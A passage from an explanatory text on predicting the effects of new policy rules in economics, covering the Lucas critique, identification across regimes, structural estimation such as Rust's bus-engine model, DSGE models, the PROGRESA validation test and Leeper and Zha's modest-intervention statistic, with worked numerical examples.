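Now the bank announces that it will fight slumps by setting m(t) = 0.5·m(t−1) − 0.8·y(t−1). If the first equation still holds under the new rule, output becomes y(t) = u(t), and a bad year no longer carries over into the next. If the second still holds, the public can predict the money supply exactly, so there are no surprises and slumps last as long as before. The variance of output is then about 2.8 times what it would be under the first equation.

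Sargent's proof covers much more general equations, with many past values of both variables. In a plain-language account of it, *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, he concluded that observations from a single regime can never show which equation survives a change of regime. But the result depends on how much each theory leaves open. Estimating the −0.5 would refute a theory that rules out any effect from last year's money. Bennett McCallum objected in 1979 in *On the observational inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models*, and Sargent replied in the same issue.

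### Adding a second regime

Sargent's remedy was to look for changes of regime and check which equation stays the same across them. In the audit example, suppose the auditor once announced a rate of 0.2, with the penalty still at 2, and violations fell to 0.6. Agents who weigh penalties would respond this way, while habitual agents would have stayed at 0.8. If gains are evenly spread, the second regime also determines the share of habitual agents, because only h = 0 fits. Had violations fallen only to 0.7, half the agents would have to be habitual, and the prediction for an announced rate of 0.3 would be 0.6.

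This inference assumes that nothing else changed between the two regimes. Suppose breaking the rule became less profitable in the same year, so that only 60 per cent of agents had gains above 0.2. Habitual agents would then also have broken it at a rate of 0.6, and the analyst would credit the audits with an effect they did not have.

Real breaks seldom give such a clear answer. Salih Neftci and Sargent found that the American monetary rule had changed in 1965, and they tested both kinds of equation for stability across that date. If the equation in which any change matters had been stable, a shift as large as the one they saw would have had a probability of 0.002. For the equation in which only surprises matter, the probability was 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In monthly data for 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, the corresponding probabilities were 0.008 and 0.076.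 The results favour the theory that only surprises matter, but its equation only narrowly passed both tests, and Sargent called the evidence fragmentary.

Unless the analyst assumes that gains are evenly spread, even two clean regimes give only a range for the violation rate under a third. Suppose all agents do weigh penalties. The two violation rates then show that 20 per cent of agents have gains below 0.2, another 20 per cent between 0.2 and 0.4, and the remaining 60 per cent above 0.4. At an audit rate of 0.3 the threshold rises to 0.6, but the records don't show how many of that 60 per cent have gains between 0.4 and 0.6. If all of them do, violations will fall to 0. If none do, violations will stay at 0.6. The data therefore limit the violation rate to between 0 and 0.6, compared with between 0 and 0.8 from the first regime alone.

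A rate of 0.15 is a much easier case because it lies between the two rates the auditor has tried. Violations must then be between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the distribution of gains.

For the rate of 0.3, the mild assumption that large gains are no more common than small ones removes most of the range. Since 20 per cent of agents have gains between 0.2 and 0.4, at most 20 per cent can have gains between 0.4 and 0.6, so violations will be at least 0.4. Predicting exactly 0.4 requires the full assumption that gains are evenly spread, and an analyst who reports only that figure hides how much it depends on the assumption.

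Charles Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, complained that research on taxes and work imposes strong assumptions about preferences that lack foundation. He assumed only that people want more income and more leisure, and asked what can be inferred about their working hours under a new tax from their hours under the current one. Sometimes the answer is only a bound. His problem is harder than the auditor's, where a higher expected penalty can only discourage violations. A higher income tax makes an hour of work less rewarding, but it also leaves people poorer, so they may work less or more.

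### What an assumption buys

Suppose the auditor wants to keep the audit rate at 0.1 and raise the penalty to 4. Agents have never faced this pair, but if they care only about the audit rate times the penalty, it gives them the same reason to comply as a rate of 0.2 with a penalty of 2, because both products are 0.4. The prediction is therefore 0.6, the rate the auditor already observed under that earlier pair. This holds for any distribution of gains, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate one.

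Marschak had this kind of shortcut in mind in 1953. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), a survey of monetary economics, uses the term "Marschak's maxim" for the idea that the combination of parameters needed to answer a policy question is often easier to identify than the individual parameters.

The shortcut fails if agents are risk-averse. Suppose a penalty of 4 weighs on them three times as heavily as a penalty of 2. At an audit rate of 0.1, the expected burden is then 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and with evenly spread gains violations fall to 0.4 instead of 0.6. Risk aversion can't be detected in the existing records because the penalty was 2 in both observed regimes. It could be detected under a regime with an audit rate of 0.05 and a penalty of 4, where the product is 0.2. Violations should be 0.8 if only the product matters, and lower if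 agents are risk-averse.

Misperceived audit rates can also invalidate the prediction, though some errors are harmless. If agents think every audit rate is one and a half times its true value, the two products still match (0.15 × 4 and 0.3 × 2), and the prediction of 0.6 for violations is still correct. But if they exaggerate only the rare audits, mistaking a rate of 0.1 for 0.15 while judging 0.2 correctly, they perceive the new pair's product as 0.6, which is higher than any they have faced. The analyst can then say only that violations will be between 0 and 0.6.

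If only the product matters, observing agents at 0.1 and 4 after observing them at 0.2 and 2 adds nothing about their gains, because the product is 0.4 in both regimes. Assumptions can overlap in the same way. In *A Note on the Identification Step*, Keränen (2026) found a case in published work. Beraja (2023) had proposed a method for predicting the effect of a new policy rule without a fully specified model. The method takes all the models that fit the old regime equally well and uses restrictions from economic theory to choose among them.

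Each equation in Beraja's example has twelve unknown coefficients. Fitting the data gives six conditions and theory gives six more, but one of the twelve is redundant. Two of the theoretical restrictions exclude last period's interest rate and the current monetary policy shock from the equation. In this example, those two variables move the economy in the same direction, in the ratio 0.6 to 1, so any equation that fits the data and excludes one must also exclude the other. That leaves eleven independent conditions for twelve coefficients, so several models satisfy them all, and those models can give different predictions under the new rule. The flaw is in the example and in one clause of a theorem, which Keränen repairs. His note also gives a way to check for such redundancy using only the fitted model and the list of restrictions.

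### When the effect of the response is unknown

The auditor knows what it wants agents to do, but a designer may want to improve something that agents affect only indirectly, without knowing which of their actions improve it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) considers a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers. But if contributions and skill are correlated only because skilled people contribute more, the company gets only extra contributions, which the paper calls gaming. Records from before the score was introduced may look the same in both cases.

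"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that designing a scoring rule to improve an outcome requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find a scoring rule that improves the outcome, or correctly report that none exists. Take two directly linked variables, A and B, and apply the procedure to a case where people can freely change A and nothing else, and the goal is to raise B. A causes B if the procedure finds a scoring rule, and B causes A if it reports that none exists. Repeating this for every linked pair would give the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Past records alone do not generally reveal those directions, so no such procedure can work from them alone.

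The proof assumes that a change in a cause can always raise its effect on average, and that the designer knows how hard each change is for the agents. A real designer may have to learn this, since it determines how people respond. It can also make a seemingly bad score work. Even if contributions do nothing for skill, rewarding them will raise skill when the easiest way to contribute more is to become a better programmer first. Miller and colleagues do not claim that good incentives are impossible to design, and experiments can reveal causal directions that records cannot. A later extension, *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), still described the field as far from ready for use in real social settings.

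### Behaviour that never occurs, and several equilibria

Some questions stay open however many regimes the analyst observes. In a standard model of monetary policy, inflation stays on one path because of how the central bank would respond if inflation left it. Since inflation never leaves the path, the data contain no instance of that response. Vansteenberghe takes this point from work by John Cochrane and concludes that no data from such an economy, before or after a change of regime, could refute a claim about the response. Similarly, if an auditor's threatened penalty deters everyone, the auditor's records cannot show whether it would impose the penalty.

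Even an analyst who knows every parameter may also be left with a set of possible answers, because a game can have several equilibria. In Hammond and colleagues' university example, there are three kinds of equilibrium, in which the worker's average payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5. Seeing one worker at university rules out the first, in which nobody attends, and leaves 4 and 3.5. So data can narrow the set by showing which equilibrium people have been playing. But a new rule may create new equilibria or move people from one to another, and records from the old regime do not show which equilibrium they will reach.

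### A checklist for a prediction

- Which regimes do the data cover? Two policy rules that give agents the same incentives count as one.
- Who knew of each rule when choosing how to behave? A change that agents did not know about reveals only the decision rule they already had.
- What does the prediction hold constant? In the audit example this includes the distribution of gains, how heavily agents weigh a penalty and how they perceive the audit rate.
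- Does the new rule lie inside the observed range, measured by what agents care about? If only the product matters, an audit rate of 0.1 with a penalty of 4 is inside it, and a rate of 0.3 with a penalty of 2 is outside.

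## Structural estimation: recover goals and beliefs, then solve again

Records from one or two regimes allowed an exact prediction about a third only when the analyst also assumed something about how agents choose. Structural estimation makes such assumptions explicit and gets as much from them as it can. The analyst uses past choices to estimate what agents want and expect, then works out what agents with those goals would do under the new policy rule. The procedure has six steps:

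1. Choose what to hold constant, such as preferences or the rate at which machines wear out, and state the changes it is supposed to survive.
2. Write down each agent's payoffs, constraints, information and beliefs, with the unknown quantities left as parameters.
3. Find the parameter values under which the model best reproduces the observed choices.
4. Replace the old policy rule with the new one.
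5. Solve for the decision rules the agents would now choose and, if they affect one another, for the new equilibrium.
6. Repeat the exercise under other defensible assumptions and report how far the answer moves.

Step 5 takes the most work, and an analyst can be tempted to do only half of it by changing today's payoffs without changing what the agents expect in the future.

### A replacement problem in numbers

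In one example, each owner has a machine that is either good or worn. A worn machine costs an extra $230 a year to run. Each year, the owner of a worn machine gets a replacement quote that is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. A good machine has an 80 per cent chance of still being good a year later, and owners multiply next year's costs by a discount factor of 0.9.

An owner replaces the machine if the quote is below a limit:

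limit = 230 + 0.9 × 0.8 × D

Here D is the expected extra cost of starting a year with a worn machine instead of a good one. Replacing now saves $230 this year, and it saves D next year if the machine is still good. But D also depends on the limit. An owner with a worn machine pays the quote when it is low, and otherwise bears a burden exactly equal to the limit. Averaging over all possible quotes gives

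D = limit − limit² / 2,000

Both equations hold when the limit is $500 and D is $375, so owners replace half of all worn machines each year. An analyst can also run the calculation backwards. If owners replace half of worn machines, the limit must be $500, so D is $375 and the extra running cost is $500 − 0.72 × $375 = $230.

The government now pays $200 towards every replacement, permanently. An analyst who keeps the value of future savings at its old figure of 0.72 × 375 = $270 will raise the limit from $500 to $700 and predict that owners replace 70 per cent of worn machines. But owners will also get the subsidy next year, so having a worn machine then will be less costly. With a limit of $700 and the subsidy in place, D is 700 − 245 − 200 = $255. That lowers the limit to $614, which changes D again. Repeating the calculation gives limits of $592 and $586, and it settles at $584. Owners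 therefore replace 58 per cent of worn machines, so the subsidy adds 8 percentage points instead of the 20 the analyst predicted.

The 70 per cent figure would be correct for a subsidy that owners know will last only one year. If the government announces a permanent subsidy a year in advance, more owners wait for it. The owners' limit this year falls to $384, and the replacement rate drops from 50 to 38 per cent.

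All of this depends on the discount factor, which the analyst assumed. An owner who ignores the future and faces an extra running cost of $500 would also replace half of all worn machines, so the old replacement rate cannot distinguish between the two owners. But this owner would respond to the permanent subsidy by replacing 70 per cent of worn machines.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The machine example is a small case of *dynamic discrete choice*, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a short list of options and each choice affects the situation it faces later. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied the idea to Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when each bus should get a new or rebuilt engine. Rust had ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records, and estimated the model on 104 buses.

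For each bus and month, he wrote Zurcher's payoffs as

keep: −c(x) + ε(keep)

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε(replace)

The variable x is the mileage since the last replacement, and RC is the cost of replacing the engine. The function c(x) is the monthly operating cost, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. The ε terms stand for things Zurcher knew and Rust did not, such as a lack of free service bays or a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. Without the ε terms, the model would imply that he replaced every engine at the same mileage.

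The value of an option, v, is its payoff now, leaving out ε, plus the discounted value of choosing well from next month on. Rust assumed that the ε terms follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the extreme value distribution, which leads to a simple formula:

probability of replacing = exp(v(replace)) / [exp(v(keep)) + exp(v(replace))]

Rust estimated how mileage accumulates directly from the odometer records and assumed that Zurcher's beliefs matched it. He estimated the costs with a *nested fixed point* algorithm. An inner loop takes trial costs and recalculates future values until they stop changing, as in the machine example. An outer loop compares the resulting choice probabilities with Zurcher's actual decisions and adjusts the costs to improve the fit.

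Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses on average 57,600 miles sooner than those in the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more. The estimates suggest he did so because he believed that monthly maintenance costs rose faster on the newer buses, by about $3.75 for every 5,000 miles compared with $1.70 on the older ones. Rust had no maintenance cost data to check this against, but he did show Zurcher several curves of how the chance of replacement rises with mileage. Zurcher picked the gently rising ones, which came from Rust's preferred cost functions.

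The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is weaker than the paper's reputation might suggest. Rust compared a discount factor of 0.9999 a month with one of zero. The test rejected zero for the newer buses with a p-value of 0.03, and for the 1975 buses the p-value was 0.053. Pooling the buses made the rejection much stronger, but Rust's other tests indicated that the groups should not be pooled. The difference in fit also nearly vanished when he allowed more flexible cost functions, for the same reason that two different owners could explain the machine data. Rust relied partly on plausibility. By his conversion into dollars, if Zurcher ignored the future, he would have to believe that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs some $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with $225 in the forward-looking estimate. Ferrall (2023) repeated the estimation in *Was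 Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and found a discrepancy in the data processing, but it left the p-values essentially unchanged.

Rust then varied the price of an engine and solved the model again at each price. This produced a demand curve that he could not have estimated by regressing replacements on prices, because engine prices had hardly changed during the ten years. At the actual parts cost of $4,343, the forward-looking and short-sighted versions predict the same number of replacements. At other prices their predictions differ, and replacements respond much more strongly to price in the short-sighted version. Rust had no large price change with which to test the two curves, so the choice between them depends on the assumptions about costs and discounting.

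To keep the problem tractable, Rust assumed that, once mileage is known, the unobserved factors in one month don't help predict those in the next. A test rejected this assumption for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15). He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses explained the rejection.

### Estimation without solving, and games

The nested method solves the agent's whole problem again for every trial set of parameters. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that an analyst can often avoid this by inferring from observed choices how agents value the future. The backward calculation for the machines used this shortcut to get the limit from the replacement rate of one half, D from the limit, and the running cost by subtraction. In a model with Rust's formula, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of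 their probabilities. If 73 per cent of firms in some situation enter a market and 27 per cent stay out, entering is worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more than staying out.

A two-step estimator first measures how often agents choose each option in each situation, and how situations change. It then finds the payoffs that make those choices optimal. This reduces computation most in games, where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A nested method would have to compute an equilibrium for every trial set of parameters, and would need a rule for choosing among equilibria when there are several. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, avoid this by estimating every player's decision rule from the data. They simulate what a player earns under its own rule and under slightly different ones, while its rivals keep to theirs.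 The estimated payoffs are those under which the observed rule does at least as well as the alternatives.

In the audit game, the analyst can recover both sides' payoffs without solving for an equilibrium. Suppose the records show an audit rate of 0.2 and a violation rate of 0.6, and the analyst can see agents' gains. Agents break the rule when their gain exceeds 0.4, so the penalty must be equivalent to a loss of 0.4/0.2 = 2 for them. The auditor checks some agents and not others, so it must be indifferent between auditing and not auditing. An audit must therefore cost 0.6 times the value of catching a violation.

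This shortcut works if all the data come from one equilibrium. If half the records came from markets where firms fight every new entrant and half from markets where they give way, the average decision rule would describe neither kind of market. The shortcut also helps only with estimation. To predict the effect of doubling a penalty, the analyst still has to solve the game under the new penalty, because the auditor's estimated decision rule describes behavior under the old one.

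### Predictions that survive unknown payoffs

Analysts cannot recover all the payoffs in a dynamic model from choices alone. If agents have A options in each of X situations, there are A × X payoffs to find, but the data provide only (A − 1) × X independent choice probabilities. Analysts therefore add X assumptions, often by setting some payoffs to zero. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions depend on those assumptions.

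In their numerical example, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 a period to stay, and receives 10 in scrap value when it leaves. Money next period is worth 0.95 of money now. An analyst who wrongly sets the scrap value to zero can still explain every choice. The firm's incentives stay the same if the analyst lowers the entry cost by 9.5, the discounted value of the lost scrap, and raises the fixed cost by 0.5. The estimated entry cost is then −0.5. An analyst who instead sets the fixed cost to zero gets an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. This is equivalent to adding a refundable deposit and lowering the fixed cost to make up for the interest the firm forgoes.

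A government now considers paying each entrant either a flat subsidy of 0.9 or 10 per cent of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so both subsidies equal 0.9. The table shows the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is low, which is 73.0 per cent without a subsidy.

| Version of the model | Entry cost | Flat subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
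| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

All three versions give the same prediction for the flat subsidy. Their predictions for the percentage subsidy differ because its size depends on a number the data do not identify. Ten per cent is a very large subsidy if that number is 113.5, but a small tax if it is −0.5.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues trace the pattern to what the data do reveal, which is the difference in present value between always choosing one option and always choosing another. This assumes that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unobserved factors. A prediction is identified if it needs only that difference and amounts the analyst already knows. Several common cases follow:

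- Adding a known amount to a payoff gives an identified prediction, provided the amount is in the same units as the estimated payoffs. The effect on agents' welfare is identified too.
- Removing an option is also safe if the remaining options lead to the same future situations as before.
- Changing payoffs by different percentages, or giving one group the entry costs of another, generally is not.
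- Changing how situations evolve is generally unsafe, but it is safe in many applied models. If an analyst has measured how profits depend on demand, for example, the effect of more volatile demand is identified even though the entry cost is not.

Rust's demand curve illustrates the third case. If a rise in mechanics' wages raises replacement costs by a percentage, choices alone do not identify how demand responds. Rust got an answer by assuming that the cost of replacement is the same at every mileage and fixing the operating cost of a new engine at zero.

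The problem also arises with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated a model of American landowners deciding each year whether to plant crops. One version set the fixed payoff from leaving land out of crops to zero, as an earlier study had done. The other used land sale prices to estimate that payoff, and rejected the zero. Both gave the same long-run response of planting to crop returns. For a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, they predicted responses in opposite directions. (Using sale prices requires an assumption of its own, that the price of a field equals its value to the owner.)

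The results for games are narrower because they cover only one player's best response while its rivals' decision rules stay fixed. A new policy rule is likely to change those decision rules.

### Solving a whole economy again

Macroeconomists first tried to meet Lucas's objection with the models they already had. One early technique kept a forecasting model's equations but required people's expectations in it to be rational, so that they changed with the policy under study. An economist used it to simulate different constant rates of money growth in versions of two American models, the St. Louis Fed model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model. The technique corrects the expectations that appear explicitly in a model, but it leaves unchanged any other coefficient that reflects the old policy rule.

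*Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models start further back, from the choices of households and firms. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's work of 1982 is the usual starting point, and central banks now use such models widely. A very small one has three equations:

households: y = E[y next] − (i − E[π next])

firms: π = E[π next] + 0.25·y + u

central bank: i = 1.5·π

Here y is output relative to its normal level, π is inflation, i is the interest rate, and E marks what people expect for the next period. Households spend less today when the interest rate is high relative to expected inflation. Firms raise prices faster when output is high or when they expect inflation. The term u is a shock to firms' costs, and half of it carries over into each following period. The third equation is the policy rule, and the analyst treats the other two as structural.

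Suppose u rises by 1 point. If people know the rule, they expect inflation and output to move halfway back to normal each period, and the equations give inflation of 1 and output 2 per cent below normal. Now the bank announces a tougher rule, i = 2·π. An analyst who keeps the old expectations will find that the same shock raises inflation by 0.92. Solving again with expectations that match the new rule gives 0.80. The tougher rule lowers inflation partly because firms expect less of it and so raise their prices less today. An analyst who keeps the old expectations therefore misses more than half of the reduction.

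The answer depends on people knowing and believing the new rule, and on the coefficient staying at 0.25. The coefficient reflects, among other things, how often firms change their prices. In a common version due to Guillermo Calvo, each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any period. If the tougher rule led firms to change prices less often and the coefficient fell to 0.15, the same shock would raise inflation by 1.05, slightly more than under the old rule.

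### A test against an experiment

A model that fits the data used to build it may still fail under a new policy rule, especially since researchers often revise a model until it fits. A better test is to predict the effect of a policy change that is absent from those data. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) applies this test to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that pays poor families when their children attend school regularly. The government introduced it in rural areas as a randomised experiment, with 320 villages receiving the programme and 186 serving as controls. Payments began in autumn 1998 and averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of the average family's income. More than three quarters of the money was for schooling.

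Todd and Wolpin modelled how couples decide when to have children and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They estimated the model from the control villages and from the other villages before payments began, so no family in the data had received the subsidy. They could still predict its effect because children's wages differed. A family that sends a child to school gives up the child's wage, and a school subsidy reduces that loss.

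Suppose a child could earn 100 and the subsidy pays 40 for attending school. The family has its other income plus 100 if the child works, or plus 40 if the child attends. A family without the subsidy has the same two options if its other income is 40 higher and its child could earn 60. The choices of such families therefore help predict the effect of the subsidy, much as a rate of 0.2 with a penalty of 2 substituted for a rate of 0.1 with a penalty of 4 in the audit example. The full model covers many years and many children, so it needs more assumptions than this comparison.

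Todd and Wolpin then compared the predicted increases in school attendance with the differences the experiment had produced, and reported that the two were close. They reached the same conclusion in the 2006 published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. They also used the model to search for a better programme, and found a payment schedule predicted to raise schooling more at a similar cost.

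The agreement is good evidence for the model's account of how families trade a child's earnings against school, with some qualifications. The follow-up surveys already existed when Todd and Wolpin wrote, so the test was not blind. They had to assume that subsidy money affects families in the same way as money a child earns, because only data from families receiving payments could show a difference. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago used such data and allowed the two effects to differ. Control families might also have expected to join the programme later and changed their behaviour in advance. Todd and Wolpin reasoned that this would make the model fit 1998 worse than 1997, before the programme began, but it fitted both years about equally well. The experiment tested only one payment schedule, so the forecasts for very different programmes, such as a single bonus for finishing junior secondary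 school, had no comparable check.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) of a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire. A structural model estimated on earlier data predicted the workers' response better than a purely statistical model did. Keane and Wolpin (1997) studied young men's careers, and their structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version that assumed the men ignored the future did not produce credible forecasts.

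### When structural parameters move

Calling a parameter structural is an assumption that can be false. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez, who specialise in estimating DSGE models, call the label unfortunate in *Estimating DSGE Models*. To check the assumption, they estimated a model in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007) whose parameters could drift over time and whose agents took that drift into account. They found strong evidence that the central bank's responses had changed, which doesn't threaten the method because it allows policy rules to change. But the parameters describing how firms and households set prices had also moved, and their movements were correlated with inflation.

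We would expect this if firms reconsider their prices more often when inflation is high. The fixed chance of changing a price in Calvo's model would then be a decision rule mistaken for a constraint, and the 0.25 in the small model would depend on the policy rule. The correlation does not prove that policy caused the drift, since some other error in the model could make the estimates move with inflation. Either way, we cannot safely hold those parameters fixed while changing how the central bank responds to inflation.

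A model's parameters can also change when nobody's preferences do, if the model treats many different people as one. Suppose jobs pay 100 and each person works if the wage after tax exceeds a personal minimum, with minimums spread evenly between 40 and 100. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, two thirds of people work, and a 1 per cent rise in take-home pay increases employment by 2 per cent. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, one third work, and the same rise increases employment by 3 per cent. An economist who fits a single representative worker to the totals would wrongly conclude that willingness to work had become more responsive to pay, when the tax had instead changed which people are close to their minimum.

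Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2013), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, simulated an economy of varied households that cannot fully insure themselves and either have a job or do not. They then fitted a representative-household model to the economy's aggregate data under different fiscal policies. The estimated preference and technology parameters changed with the policy, although the true ones had not. The resulting errors in policy predictions were large relative to the uncertainty implied by the fitted model, so the usual margins of error would have understated them.

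Beliefs raise a similar problem. If an analyst who doubts rational expectations assumes that people correct their last forecast by a fraction g of its error, treating g as structural is risky, because a sensible choice of g depends on the policy rule. Suppose a variable has a lasting component that changes at random and temporary noise with twice the variance of those changes. The best g is then 0.5. If erratic policy makes the variance of the noise six times as large, the best g falls to 0.25, because a surprise is now more likely to be temporary. In *Adaptive Expectations, Underparameterization and the Lucas Critique*, Evans and Ramey (2006) found that Lucas's objection still applies to agents who use simple rules of this kind but choose the best one of its type. The objection does not apply only if people keep the same g however badly it performs.

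When a parameter that was assumed fixed turns out to move, structural modellers can replace it with a choice. For example, if firms change prices more often under high inflation, a model can give them a cost of changing a price and let them decide when to pay it. Modellers can also replace the single representative household with many different ones. Each repair makes the model harder to solve and relies on a new constant, such as the cost of changing a price, which may be more stable than the old one but still needs testing.

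Another answer is that the alternatives also need assumptions. Todd and Wolpin point out that a statistical model must assume a functional form to predict beyond the policies already tried, and that its users also revise it until it fits. This is a fair point about policies far outside past experience. It is less persuasive when a very similar change has already happened, because the analyst can then use the observed response and drop many of the assumptions about payoffs.

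An analyst can also report a range of answers that reflects uncertainty about the payoffs. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that only a narrow set of predictions in these models is identified exactly, and they study the range of answers the data allow under mild assumptions. In the entry example, the range for the percentage subsidy would include both 72.5 and 99.8 per cent unless the analyst could rule out a negative entry cost or an implausibly large one. Even rough knowledge of the entry cost would narrow the range considerably.

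## Predicting from past policy shocks without a full model

An adviser often has only one question about a new policy rule. A structural model can answer many, but each extra assumption it requires could be wrong. Marschak's maxim is to estimate only the combination of parameters needed to answer that one question. The auditor did this when it used violations at an audit rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 2 to predict violations at a rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 4.

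*Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) places the maxim between two approaches. Structural econometricians wanted models that could forecast the effects of many different policies, but by the 1980s some of their estimates looked absurd, and others changed greatly with the assumptions. Many economists turned instead to experiments, or to natural events that resemble them, to measure the effects of particular programmes, but they often did not say which economic question a measured effect answered. An analyst who follows the maxim starts from the question, as structural econometricians do, but makes fewer assumptions and gets results that others can check more easily. The drawback is that a combination that answers one question may be useless for another.

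### Sufficient statistics and small changes

In 2009, Raj Chetty surveyed a large literature in which economists use a model to find the few measurable responses that determine whether a policy change does more good than harm. They call these responses *sufficient statistics*.

In the audit example, suppose each violation does harm of 1 to other people. The penalty is a payment from the agent to the auditor, so it cancels out of the total. The audit rate is 0.1, the penalty is 2, and the auditor announces a slightly higher rate. The agents who now stop breaking the rule are those who gained only about 0.2 from it. Each of them gives up 0.2 and spares other people a harm of 1, so

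benefit of a small rise = 0.8 × fall in violations − cost of the extra audits

The auditor only has to measure how far violations fall. The formula holds whether all agents weigh penalties or half act from habit, because habitual agents do not contribute to the fall.

The formula becomes inaccurate for a large change. If gains are evenly spread and the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, violations fall by 0.4, and the formula puts the benefit at 0.32 per agent before the cost of audits. But some of the agents who stop had gains of nearly 0.6, and the average gain given up is 0.4, so the true benefit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The auditor may also not know that violations will fall by 0.4, because it has measured the response only near the current rate. A sufficient statistic can change with the policy rule, so it is safest for policy changes too small to alter it much.

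### Ordinary moves within a regime

In macroeconomics the most useful measured responses are those to *policy shocks*, which are departures from the usual policy rule that are not responses to the state of the economy. Suppose a central bank normally raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and one month sets it a quarter of a point higher than the rule implies, for reasons unrelated to the economy. The extra quarter point is a policy shock, and what happens afterwards is evidence of how interest rates affect the economy. A rise that follows the rule is poor evidence, because the inflation that prompted it also affects what happens next.

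If most policy actions are ordinary moves within a regime, as Christopher Sims argued, an analyst can predict their effects from past policy shocks. But the analyst has to know when a move is no longer ordinary. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2002) proposed a test that splits the effect of an action in two. The direct effect is what happens if people keep believing that the current regime is in place. The *expectations-formation effect* is the further response when people revise their beliefs about which regime they are in. Lucas's objection concerns the second effect, which a linear model fitted to one regime leaves out.

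An intervention is a planned sequence of policy shocks ε(1), ..., ε(K) over K months, in units of the usual shock's standard deviation. Let C(s) be the effect of a one-unit shock on some variable, such as the price level, s months later. The test statistic is

η* = [C(K−1)·ε(1) + ... + C(0)·ε(K)] / √[C(0)² + ... + C(K−1)²]

The statistic η* is the plan's direct effect after K months divided by the standard deviation of the effect that K months of ordinary shocks would have. Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if η* lies between −2 and 2.

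Suppose a shock changes the price level by the same amount however long ago it occurred. The C terms then cancel, and η* is the sum of the shocks divided by √K. With K = 48 months, one shock of 2 standard deviations gives 2/6.9, or about 0.3. A shock of two thirds of a standard deviation in the same direction every month gives 32/6.9, or about 4.6, although no single month would look unusual. Ordinary shocks go in both directions and partly offset each other, so a long run in one direction is much stronger evidence of a new regime than one large surprise.

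Leeper and Zha tried the statistic in a simulated economy where money growth switches at random between regimes averaging about 3 and 13 per cent a year. People see money growth but have to infer the regime. Starting from the low-growth regime, the steady push scored 4.5 for prices and 3.5 for output. Over four years, the public's confidence that the low-growth regime still held fell from 98 to 4 per cent. That change in beliefs lowered output by nearly 4 per cent, roughly cancelling the direct effect. When the same total came as four enormous monthly shocks, people soon decided that the regime had changed, but changed their minds after the shocks stopped. Four years later, these shifts in beliefs had almost no remaining effect on output.

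The statistic measures how unusual a plan is, and this is only a rough guide to what people will conclude from the plan. When the two regimes had average money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent, the steady push scored well above 2, but beliefs barely moved and a linear forecast would have been accurate. Missing a change in beliefs is the more dangerous error. If people already believe they are in the high-growth regime when the adviser thinks otherwise, a push of only 0.2 a month scores 1.3 for prices and 1.0 for output, yet it changes beliefs enough to make the output forecast badly wrong. Leeper and Zha's safeguard is to also compute the statistic for the shocks of the previous few years, to see whether they could have shifted beliefs.

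They also applied the test to the US Federal Reserve, using a model fitted to data from 1959 to 1998. In September 1990 its main interest rate was 8.20 per cent. Holding the rate there for four years would have required ever larger positive shocks, and this plan scored −7.1 for output. Raising the rate to 8.70 per cent in October and 8.95 per cent for the next three months scored −0.7 for output and −1.5 for prices, so this second plan was modest. Even so, compared with the path the Federal Reserve actually took, it raised the model's probability of a recession in 1991 from 27 to 53 per cent, and the probability that inflation would stay below 5½ per cent in both 1992 and 1993 from 36 to 57 per cent.

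The test suits a policy maker who does not want to change what people believe about the regime. It helps much less if the policy maker plans to publish a new rule and hopes people will believe it. Leeper and Zha did not address announcements of a new regime. Harrison (2014), at the Bank of England, argued that economists should apply the same test when they simulate announcements about future interest rates.

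### Building a new rule from old shocks

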